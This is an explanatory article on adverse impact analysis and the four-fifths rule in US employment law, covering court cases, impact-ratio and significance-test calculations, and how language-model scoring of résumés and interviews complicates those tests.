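# Adverse impact analysis and the four-fifths rule as a test for bias in language models that screen job candidates and score interviews

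## Adverse impact, the four-fifths rule and how language models screen applicants

US employers and regulators use adverse impact analysis to check hiring for bias. It compares the rates at which different groups of applicants pass a hiring step, whatever the reason for any difference. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978. If one group passes at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. The agencies wrote the rule with written tests, diplomas and interviews in mind. Some employers now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to score résumés and interview answers. Such a model can give the same candidate different scores on different occasions, and it is unclear how well a rule based on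 selection rates works when scores vary in this way.

*Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and its sister agencies, gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 black applicants. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass, is 60% for white applicants and 30% for black applicants. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 30/60 or 0.50. A ratio below 0.80 usually indicates adverse impact. If the employer had hired 20 of the black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.83, which would pass the four-fifths rule even though the selection rates would still differ by ten percentage points.

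### Where the rule came from

The idea behind the rule goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965. Until then, the company kept its black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the all-white operating departments. On the day the law took effect, the company began requiring new employees who wanted to work in any other department to get satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. Thirteen of the station's 14 black employees sued.

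The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the diploma and test requirements, and the Court of Appeals upheld them for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. The Court had census figures showing that 34% of white men and 12% of black men in North Carolina had finished high school by 1960. It also had figures from another case, in which 58% of white and 6% of black test-takers had passed a battery that included Duke Power's two tests. The black rate was about 0.35 of the white rate in the first comparison and 0.10 in the second, though the Court did not calculate a ratio or set a threshold.

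An employer could still defend such a requirement by showing business necessity, but Duke Power could not. It had adopted both requirements without meaningful study of whether they predicted performance, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions.

*Griggs* did not specify how large a difference must be to count as adverse impact. On August 25, 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly answered that question with the four-fifths rule, in the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), published in the Federal Register in March, the agencies explained that they intended the rule as a practical way to keep enforcement staff's attention on serious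 differences, not as a legal definition.

In 1989 the Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* made disparate impact cases harder to win. Congress responded with the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which amended Title VII. Congress found that *Wards Cove* had weakened federal civil rights protections, and one stated purpose of the Act was to write the *Griggs* concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" into the statute. Congress did not include the 80% figure, so the four-fifths rule remains agency guidance. The Labor Department's copy of the Guidelines was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on June 16, 2026, but the Guidelines are now under federal challenge.

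### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Adverse impact is a statistical finding, while disparate impact is the legal claim that a neutral practice causes adverse impact without adequate justification. Software has blurred the two terms. Watkins and Chen (2024) traced how a "disparate impact" metric, borrowed from the four-fifths rule, spread through the toolkits that programmers use to check algorithms for fairness, and discussed the problems that arise when people apply it in settings where the original legal terms have force. A toolkit can compute an impact ratio, but it cannot establish disparate impact, which also depends on whether the practice is justified.

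The claimant must first show that a particular practice, such as a test, a height requirement or an automated score, causes a disparity. Showing that a company employs few women is not enough. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, Title VII lets the claimant treat the whole process as one practice. This could matter for software that combines many considerations into a single number.

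If the claimant shows adverse impact, the employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC warned in a letter describing these steps that an employer offering no justification will probably be liable. Even if the employer justifies the practice, the claimant may still prove that another available practice would serve the employer's purposes with less impact on the protected group.

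The Guidelines similarly say that where two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. A language-model screener offers very many alternatives to compare, since rewording an instruction or moving a cutoff creates a new procedure with almost no effort. But someone still has to test whether the new procedure picks good employees equally well.

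An impact ratio is therefore relevant mainly to the first step. An employer is not automatically liable at a ratio of 0.60 and can still be liable at 0.95. The EEOC and the other agencies answered "No" when asked whether the rule tolerates up to 20% discrimination, and added that unlawful discrimination may be present with a gap of any size.

Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, is a separate claim from adverse impact. It concerns treating people unequally because of race, sex or another protected trait, and a single rejected applicant can bring it. An employer who instructed a screening model to mark women down would be discriminating intentionally even if the women who applied were so well qualified that their selection rate matched the men's. Suppose instead that an employer's scoring scheme gives points for unbroken employment, and women pass less often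 because more of them have taken years out to raise children. The employer did not intend to disadvantage women, but the scheme may have an adverse impact on them, and the employer would then have to justify it. An employer cannot defend disparate treatment with that kind of justification. Under the EEOC Guidelines, an employer may not impose even a properly validated test on one group if it did not require others to take it.

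Language models make it harder to distinguish disparate treatment from adverse impact, because a model might score a résumé lower for the name at the top without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. Selection rates alone can't identify this penalty. A group's rate can be lower because of applicants' names, the scoring scheme or a real difference in experience, and a penalty on names may not show up in the totals if the group's applicants are stronger in other respects.

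### What the Guidelines require

The EEOC and the other agencies defined a selection procedure as "any measure, combination of measures, or procedure used as a basis" for an employment decision. The definition covers everything from paper-and-pencil tests to casual interviews and unscored application forms, but not recruiting, such as advertising a vacancy to attract a particular group. A language model's score counts as a selection procedure when an employer relies on it to decide which applicants advance. An employer that buys the tool from a vendor is still responsible for compliance, and the agencies do not accept promotional literature or a product's general reputation as evidence that it is valid. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability discrimination, which other statutes govern.

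The four-fifths rule is stated in one sentence, followed by several qualifications. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" by enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four-fifths generally will not. The word "generally" allows for exceptions in both cases.

A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The agencies illustrate this in the EEOC questions and answers with a ban on hiring anyone with an arrest record. If the ban would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationally, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, and the impact ratio is about 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the national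 numbers are large enough to rule out chance, so the agencies would find adverse impact. This exception matters when software screens thousands of applications, because small gaps then affect many people and are easier to distinguish from chance. A smaller gap can also count if the employer's conduct has discouraged applicants of one group more than others.

A gap larger than a fifth may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The agencies gave the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, and their ratio of 0.75 fails the rule. But if the employer had hired one more black applicant in place of a white one, the black rate would be 20% and the white rate just under 19%. The agencies thought it generally wrong to demand proof of validity, or to take enforcement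 action, over a difference that one hiring decision could reverse. They made a similar allowance for unusual applicant pools, for instance when a special recruiting drive has attracted minority or female candidates unlike those who normally apply.

When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period, or at results from other employers that used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". The meaning of "the same manner" is clear enough for a printed test, but it is less clear whether two employers are using the same procedure when they license the same language model and give it different instructions.

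The agencies preferred a crude ratio to significance tests because they wanted something a personnel office could work out by hand. Significance tests measure how easily chance could have produced a gap, and when there are few hires, they often miss even a large real difference between groups.

Employers must also keep the data needed for the calculation, broken down by job. Under the EEOC Guidelines, an employer should determine at least once a year, for each job, whether the whole selection process has an adverse impact on any group that makes up 2% or more of the local labor force or of the relevant workforce. If it does, the employer must find out which components are responsible. If it does not, the agencies will not usually examine the components, a policy known as the "bottom line". An automated screen that rejects one group disproportionately can therefore escape scrutiny if later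 interviews offset the disparity. However, the policy is a choice about how to use enforcement resources. The EEOC stated in 1979 that it was not a rule of law and did not limit the agency's duty to investigate individual charges.

Under the same 1979 answers, an employer that uses one test for many jobs may assess it across all those jobs combined, provided it administers and uses the test "in the same fashion" throughout. The employer still needs job-by-job records for the overall process. A language-model screener does not clearly meet the "same fashion" condition, because the job description and scoring criteria usually change with each vacancy even if the model stays the same.

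Employers compare men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the group selected most often. They do not have to compare subgroups such as black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that "neutral and objective" procedures with no adverse impact on any race or sex were unlikely to have one on a combination of race and sex. That was a guess about the tests of the 1970s, and it may not hold for language models.

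According to the Guidelines, employers should administer and score selection procedures "under standardized conditions". How far a language model can meet this standard depends on how it arrives at a score.

### From an application to a decision

Suppose a company wants an accounts clerk and an applicant uploads a two-page résumé as a PDF. A language model works on text, so a separate program must first extract the words from the file. That program may interleave the lines of a two-column layout, or separate a date from the job it belongs to. The model cannot recover what this step loses or scrambles.

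The screening software then assembles a prompt, the complete text it sends to the model. A typical prompt contains instructions, the job description, the applicant's résumé and a rubric. The rubric is a scoring guide in ordinary language that assigns a set number of points to each qualification, such as bookkeeping experience or knowledge of the company's accounting software. The instructions might ask for a brief assessment of the applicant followed by a score from 1 to 10.

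The model generates its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Picking at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. When the reply reaches the score, the model might assign a probability of 1/2 to "7" and 1/4 each to "6" and "8". If the software sampled the score many times from that point, it would pick 7 about half the time.

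Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the chance of a 7 in this example rises to two in three, and the chances of a 6 and an 8 fall to one in six each. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches one.

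The last step turns the score into a decision. If the company invites everyone who scores 7 or more, the same résumé passes three times in four at temperature 1, five times in six at 0.5, and every time at 0. If the company instead ranks everyone and invites the top 50, the outcome also depends on the scores the model samples for the other applicants. Under the EEOC Guidelines, evidence good enough to support a pass-or-fail screen may be too weak to support ranking, and a cutoff should normally reflect the proficiency an employer would expect of an acceptable worker.

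The example understates the variation because it starts from a finished assessment, whereas in practice the software samples the assessment too. If an early sentence calls the applicant's experience "limited" in one run and "relevant" in another, the later text builds on that word and the probabilities for the score change. A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies either, because providers process many customers' requests together on shared hardware, and tiny differences in the order of the arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

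Interview scoring works in much the same way. Speech recognition software transcribes each recorded answer and may introduce errors. The prompt then combines the transcript with the question and a rubric, which might describe poor, adequate and excellent answers. The model rates each answer or skill, and the screening software combines the ratings into a total, then applies a cutoff or ranks the applicants. Ten minutes of speech produces far more text than a résumé contains, and much of it is phrasing and hesitation with no bearing on the job.

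A language-model scorer therefore differs from a fixed written rule. Anyone could apply Duke Power's diploma requirement to a stack of applications and get the same result as the company. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on adverse impact in hiring software, describes an algorithm as "a set of instructions that can be followed by a computer". A language model does run on instructions in that sense, but they specify how to multiply billions of stored numbers, called weights, not what an accounts clerk needs. The rubric describes what the clerk needs, but nobody can work out how its wording will affect a given résumé's score without running the model. The selection procedure, in the Guidelines' sense, is therefore best understood as the whole configuration that produces a decision: the model version, prompt, rubric, sampling settings, input processing and cutoff.

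Any part of a configuration, especially the model version, can change without the employer noticing much. Developers release new versions every few months and withdraw old ones. A new version has different weights, so it may score the same résumé differently under the same prompt. Some services offer a model under a general name that always points to the latest release. An employer that follows the Guidelines and totals its hires once a year may therefore be combining decisions from two or three model versions.

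## The impact ratio and the significance tests: how they are computed and when they disagree

An employer can calculate the impact ratio and run a significance test using only how many people in each group applied and how many passed. The two often disagree because the test result depends heavily on the number of applicants, while the ratio depends only on the pass rates. Both assume that the same application would get the same result every time, which may not be true of a language model.

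### The formulas

Suppose n₁ people apply from the group with the higher selection rate and x₁ of them pass, while n₂ people apply from the other group and x₂ pass. The selection rates are p₁ = x₁/n₁ and p₂ = x₂/n₂, and

impact ratio = p₂ / p₁

The usual significance test is the pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that everyone has the same chance of passing, and estimates that chance from both groups together:

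p = (x₁ + x₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The bottom of the second fraction is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that luck alone would typically produce. Courts usually call z the number of standard deviations. Each value of z corresponds to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups had equal chances. The p-value is not the probability that the employer discriminated. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 5%, the most common threshold for calling a gap statistically significant. Practitioners often round 1.96 to two. For example, training slides from NILG (2026), an association of federal contractors, give two or more standard deviations as the threshold in employment matters.

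If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. The pooled rate is 88/200 = 0.44, the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 × 0.02) = 0.070, and z is 0.12/0.070 = 1.7, which is not significant. If a much larger employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the standard error is only 0.0071, so z is 0.02/0.0071 = 2.8 and the gap is significant.

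| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 0.76 | 0.55 to 1.04 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 2.8 | 0.005 |

The interval shows why the results conflict. It gives the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, and its ends come from taking

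ln(p₂/p₁) ± 1.96 √[(1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂]

and then undoing the logarithm. The small employer's true ratio could be 0.55, a severe disparity, or slightly above 1, no disparity against women at all. The large employer almost certainly has a real gap, and it is almost certainly a small one. Neither the ratio nor the p-value conveys this by itself.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts adverse impact only where the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Neither employer in the table would meet both conditions.

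### Fisher's exact test and its rivals

The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate when there are few applicants or few hires. A common rule of thumb is to avoid it when the expected number of passes or failures in either group is below five. Analysts then often use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly.

Suppose five men and five women apply for four jobs, and the employer hires four men. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, and five of them include only men. If every set of four were equally likely, the chance of hiring four men would be 5/210, or 2.4%. Hiring four women would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 10/210, or 4.8%. The z-test gives about 1% for the same data, which overstates the evidence. If the employer hires three men and one woman instead, the impact ratio is 0.33, far below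 the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but Fisher's p-value is 0.52.

Fisher's test treats the total number of hires as fixed in advance, which suits an employer with a set number of vacancies better than one that passes everybody above a cutoff. It also tends to be too cautious, because with small numbers only a few p-values are possible. If the same ten people had applied for three jobs, even hiring three men would give a p-value of 0.17, so no result could have been significant.

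Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests by their false-alarm rates and their power, the chance of detecting a real difference. They recommended against Fisher's test and the chi-square test with Yates's correction because both were overly conservative and had much less power than the z-test. The z-test did reasonably well except in extremely small samples. But every test had low power, and they concluded that significance testing is of limited value when samples are small.

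The mid-P correction makes Fisher's test less conservative by counting only half the probability of the observed outcome. In the example of four men hired for four jobs, the one-sided probability falls from 2.4% to 1.2%. *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact* (Biddle and Morris, 2011) found in simulations that the corrected test outperformed the ordinary one across a wide range of typical conditions. The corrected test also controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples, though it sometimes had slightly less power.

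The choice of test hardly matters for large samples, but with smaller ones an employer and a plaintiff can reach different conclusions by picking different tests. The small employer in the table has a p-value of 0.09 by the z-test and about 0.12 by Fisher's. The Center for Corporate Equality assembled 70 experts for its *Technical Advisory Committee Report on Best Practices in Adverse Impact Analyses* because guidance was so scarce that professionals within one organization often disagreed about how to run the analysis.

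### How often the four-fifths rule is wrong

If every applicant in two groups of 50 has a 20% chance of selection, there is no underlying disparity, and on average ten people from each group pass. But the actual numbers vary, and a split of 11 to 8 lowers the impact ratio to 0.73. Summing the exact binomial probabilities over every possible pair of results shows that one group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the other's in 56.5% of hiring rounds. By symmetry, each group falls below that threshold in about 28% of rounds.

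That calculation lets the total number of hires vary. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early paper in *Management Science*, instead treated the number selected as fixed in advance and gave a way to compute exact probabilities of false alarms and misses. If the employer in the example always selects 20 of the 100 applicants, the ratio falls below 0.80 about 45% of the time.

False alarms become rarer as the number of applicants or the selection rate rises, so the rule is least reliable when both are low. At the same 20% selection rate, the false alarm rate falls to about 8% with 500 applicants per group and is negligible with 5,000. With 50 applicants per group and a selection rate of 80%, the ratio falls below 0.80 only about 3% of the time, because the same few people make up a smaller fraction of those selected.

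Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated more realistic hiring, in which applicants had to clear two hurdles. They drew majority and minority applicants from populations with identical average scores and varied the applicant pool from 200 to 2,000 people. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and selection ratios of 0.30 or 0.10, the rule gave false alarms 10% to 35% of the time. Such a pool has only 24 minority applicants, so one or two decisions can change the result.

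When Roth and colleagues required a significant difference as well as a low ratio, they eliminated many of the false alarms. They also simulated selection systems with group differences taken from the research literature. In these simulations, an employer that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Adding a significance test also reduced these warnings, but many of them concerned real differences, so removing them was not necessarily an improvement.

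Either test can also miss a real disparity. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, and each group has 100 applicants. The observed ratio will be 0.80 or higher by chance about 22% of the time, and the z-test will fail to reach significance about 42% of the time. If both true rates were 50%, the ratio would fall below 0.80 in about 11% of hiring rounds, and the z-test would give a false alarm in about 5%. At this sample size, the four-fifths rule therefore detects more real disparities than the z-test but raises more false alarms. An employer that acts only when both tests flag a disparity will miss at least as many real disparities as it would using the z-test alone.

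### How many applicants a significance test needs

An employer can work out in advance how many applicants a test requires. For two groups of equal size, a two-sided 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p is the average of the two true rates. For rates of 50% and 40%, this comes to about 390 applicants per group. With 100 per group the chance of detection is only 29%, and with 50 it is 17%. A non-significant result from a pool that small is thus very weak evidence that the groups have equal chances.

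A test needs more applicants to detect the same difference when the groups are unequal in size, because the smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. If 12% of applicants belong to the minority, as in the simulation by Roth and colleagues, it needs about 1,840 in total, compared with 780 when the groups are equal.

The true ratio in this example is exactly 0.80, so the observed ratio will fall below 0.80 about half the time, however many people apply. More data can make the estimate of a ratio near the threshold more precise, but the result under the four-fifths rule will still depend on tiny differences.

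### Passing and being rejected

The impact ratio also depends on whether the employer compares pass rates or rejection rates. Suppose 98% of white applicants and 95% of black applicants pass an automated screen. The ratio of pass rates is 0.97, which is close to parity. The rejection rates are 2% and 5%, so a black applicant is two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

The z-test gives the same answer for pass rates and rejection rates, because the size of the gap and p(1 − p) are the same for both. With 1,000 applicants in each group, z is 3.7. The ratio of rejection rates is not a simple fix, however, because it becomes unstable when rejections are rare. If one group had one rejection and the other had none, the disparity would appear infinite.

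Both ratios correctly describe the same data, and which one matters depends on the decision. Missing one of many interview slots is less serious than losing a job. When nearly everyone passes a screen, the ratio of pass rates can never be very low. If one group passes at 95%, the four-fifths rule indicates adverse impact only when the other group's pass rate is below 76%.

### Combining jobs

When an employer has few applicants for each job, combining applicants across jobs makes the tests more powerful because the totals are larger. Combining them can also hide a disparity, as in this example of a company hiring for two jobs.

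| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer | 160 of 200 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| Accountant | 60 of 300 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Both jobs | 220 of 500 (44%) | 208 of 500 (41.6%) | 0.95 | 0.8 |

Women do worse in both jobs, but the combined figures show almost no gap. More women applied to be packers, the job that was easier to get, and this raised their overall selection rate. Conversely, if men and women have the same selection rate within each job but women mostly apply for the more competitive one, the combined ratio will be low. Bommasani and colleagues found the first pattern in real hiring data, where overall impact ratios were above 0.8 even though many individual positions had adverse impact.

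The Mantel-Haenszel test combines jobs without mixing their selection rates. For each job, the analyst calculates how many women would be expected to pass if the successful applicants had been drawn at random from everyone who applied for that job. If a job has N applicants, of whom n are women, and m people pass, then

expected number of women = n × m / N

variance = n(N − n) × m(N − m) / [N²(N − 1)]

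The analyst adds up the shortfalls across jobs and divides by the square root of the total variance. Among the packers, 300 × 340/500 = 204 women were expected to pass, and 180 did. Among the accountants, 200 × 88/500 = 35.2 were expected to pass, and 28 did. The total shortfall is 31.2 women and the variances add up to 43.6, so z is 31.2/√43.6 = 4.7. This test shows the disparity that the combined totals hid, and it includes the accountants' results, which were too few to be significant by themselves.

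Adding up shortfalls across jobs works best when the disparity is in the same direction in every job. If 20 fewer women than expected are selected for one job and 20 more than expected for another, the two gaps cancel and the test finds no disparity, even if both gaps are real, so an analyst still needs to look at the individual jobs. The calculation also treats applications as independent, which they are not if the same person applies for several jobs and the same software scores them each time.

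### Testing many jobs

Testing every job separately makes false alarms more likely. If a company tests 20 jobs that all treat the groups equally, using a 5% threshold each time, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap. With 100 such jobs, it should expect five false alarms. Comparing several racial groups within each job adds to the number of tests.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With five jobs, each p-value must be below 0.01. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it makes real disparities much harder to detect.

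The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows some of the disparities it finds to be false, but on average no more than 5% of them if the tests are independent. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The highest-ranked p-value that is no larger than its threshold counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three jobs qualify. Four would qualify without any correction, and only one would with the Bonferroni correction.

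When Bommasani and colleagues applied the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. Some of the excluded positions may have real disparities but too few applicants to prove them, so the shorter list is not necessarily more accurate. A company deciding which jobs to look into might reasonably use the uncorrected list, but someone claiming that a particular job has adverse impact needs stronger evidence.

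### How courts choose between the measures

Courts were already using standard deviations in 1977, a year before the Uniform Guidelines adopted the four-fifths rule. In the Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the government accused a school district near St. Louis of deliberately and routinely discriminating against black teachers. The district had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them black. The parties had no reliable figures on applicants, so they compared the racial makeup of these hires with that of the teachers working in the area.

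The government wanted the labor market to include the city of St. Louis, where the school system tried to keep its teaching staff half black. With the city included, 15.4% of the area's teachers were black, and a neutral process would have been expected to hire about 62 black teachers. The district wanted to exclude the city, which lowered the share to 5.7% and the expected number to 23. The standard deviation for this comparison is √[np(1 − p)], where n is the number of hires and p is the black share of the labor market. The district actually hired 15 black teachers, which was more than six standard deviations below 62 but fewer than two below 23.

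The Court noted that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would undercut the idea that hiring was random with respect to race. It took this standard from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a jury selection case it had decided earlier that year. But it did not decide which comparison was right, and sent the case back for more evidence about the labor market. It added that statistical proof does not require precise calculations. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, reported a law clerk's calculation that even the smaller disparity had only about a 5% chance of arising randomly. That figure appears to count only shortfalls of black teachers. A two-sided test would roughly double it by also counting surpluses of the same size.

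An employer using screening software usually has records of who applied, so it can avoid the argument over labor markets. But the ratio and the significance test may still conflict. That conflict was central to *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the Boston police department's use of hair samples to test officers for drugs. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,835 tests on their white colleagues (just under 0.3%). The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, although black employees tested positive almost five times as often.

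The trial judge ruled for the department. He relied on the pass rates and rejected the plaintiffs' use of failure rates because the four-fifths rule concerns selection, not exclusion (Califano and Kappelman, 2012). The First Circuit reversed this part of the ruling. The department itself calculated the difference over the eight years as 7.14 standard deviations, and the court held that the plaintiffs did not also have to prove that the difference was large.

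To show what could go wrong with the four-fifths rule, the court imagined a force of 500 black and 1,200 white officers. If a policy led to the firing of 90 black officers and no white ones, 82% of black officers would keep their jobs, and the policy would pass the rule. If 12 white officers and three black officers received a raise, the rates would be 1% for white officers and 0.6% for black officers, and the rule would indicate adverse impact. By the z-test, the firings show the larger disparity, at about 15 standard deviations compared with 0.8 for the raises.

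The court saw arguments for requiring a disparity to be large enough to matter, which lawyers call practical significance. The Uniform Guidelines can be read that way, and a very small disparity is unlikely to reflect hidden intent to discriminate. Trying to eliminate a small disparity may also backfire, since it is hard to be confident that a replacement procedure would do better. But the court found no accepted way to measure practical significance. It also thought that size alone could not settle the question, because a small difference in firings matters more than the same difference in one part of a promotion test.

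The court expected other parts of a disparate impact case to deal with most trivial gaps. Small differences are seldom significant without very large samples, and an employer can still defend a practice that is related to the job. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs must prove that an alternative would have a smaller impact, which is difficult when the original impact is small. The significance requirement offers less protection when software screens tens of thousands of people, because very large samples are then routine. The later steps did matter in the Boston case, where the First Circuit eventually found the hair test job related but left open whether the department could have used a less harmful alternative (Mealey's, 2017).

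The court in Boston also had to deal with data combined across years. The difference was significant in three or four of the eight years, depending on how one treats borderline results such as the 1.95 standard deviations in 2006, just below the usual threshold. The department objected that many of the same people took the test every year, so the results were not independent. The court did not resolve this because the department had raised it too late and in too little detail. The plaintiffs wanted to combine all eight years to show a disparity but make the department defend more than a dozen versions of the test separately, which the court rejected as inconsistent.

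DCI Consulting, in *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department*, cited *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001) as a case before *Jones* in which a statistically significant difference was enough. Other courts have given more weight to the size of the difference. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York found no disparate impact where the difference was statistically significant but small. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argued for bringing practical significance back.

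Courts have been more consistent about the four-fifths rule. In 1985, the First Circuit refused to let a plaintiff rely on it when the sample was too small to produce a statistically significant result. The same court held in *Jones* that an employer could not use the rule to counter a significant result from a large sample. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for courts".

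### Is the rule still useful as a screen?

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) objected to treating this rule of thumb as law. In the final version of the paper, Watkins and Chen argued that an impact ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Computing the ratio also doesn't address which population to compare, a question that was central to *Hazelwood*.

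Software developers changed the rule further when they turned it into a metric. The Guidelines compare each group with the group selected most often, but the definition that Watkins and Chen criticized compares a minority with the majority. Suppose an employer selects 60% of the majority and 90% of a minority. The metric is 1.5, above the 0.80 threshold, but the majority's impact ratio under the Guidelines is 0.67, which is below it. Watkins and Chen found that several popular toolkits recommended the 80% threshold, and one described it as a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC. Another toolkit, Aequitas, applied it to quantities such as false positive rates, which the federal rule was never meant to cover. They warned that when developers tune a system to satisfy a number, that number may no longer indicate whether the system is fair.

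The 80% figure has little scientific basis. Watkins and Chen traced the rule to California guidance from 1972. According to one account they cite, the committee behind it was split between members who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. Some members wanted a significance test as the main check, but the state's enforcement staff could not realistically carry one out. The compromise was to apply the 80% test first, and a significance test only if an employer failed it.

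The best defense of the four-fifths rule is that it can serve as a quick check without being a legal definition. Anyone can calculate the ratio without choosing between Fisher's test and other significance tests. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (Bobko and Roth, 2004) acknowledges the rule's intuitive appeal and simple arithmetic while criticizing its ambiguities. The Guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) allow exceptions for ratios on either side of 0.80, so much of the criticism is about people who ignore those exceptions. In *Jones*, the First Circuit accepted that the rule could help agencies set priorities and help employers that do not want to run a fuller analysis.

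Significance tests cannot replace the impact ratio, because they do not measure the size of a gap. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% give a z of 2.8, the same as the large employer's rates of 50% and 48%. An employer or agency with many significant gaps needs a way to decide which to investigate first, and the impact ratio is a reasonable candidate.

This defense supports using a low ratio as a reason to investigate, but not the original sequence, in which a ratio above 0.80 ends the inquiry. California's enforcement staff had good reason to avoid significance tests in 1972, but a computer can now run one instantly. An employer with 20,000 applicants that stopped at a ratio of 0.96 would overlook a gap that is almost certainly real. If women had been selected at the same rate as men, 200 more of them would have passed.

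## What changes when the scorer is a language model: theory and test design

An impact ratio describes the results of a selection procedure, so the employer has to know which results came from the same procedure. This is rarely in doubt for a printed test. But an employer that rewords its screening prompt in March and receives a new model version in June has used three scorers in one year, and each may also vary from run to run. Run-to-run variation and changes to the scorer affect the ratio differently, and a test that measures one can miss the other.

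### Is a reworded prompt a new procedure?

An employer that checks its screener for adverse impact tests the whole configuration, not just the model. The Guidelines long predate language models, but they already require separate evidence for how an employer uses a test. The EEOC and the other agencies ask an employer that borrows another company's validity study to describe how its own use of the test matches the use in the study. If rewording a prompt changes who passes, the wording is part of the use, just as the choice between ranking applicants and applying a cutoff is.

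Some edits to a prompt change what the scorer is meant to measure, while others should make no difference. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, treats a prompt with an added criterion as a different instrument, but not one that only reorders the rubric's descriptions or changes the output format. An employer that adds "leadership" to its rubric has a new procedure to justify. If swapping two lines of the rubric changes who passes, the original results depended partly on an arbitrary choice in how the prompt was written.

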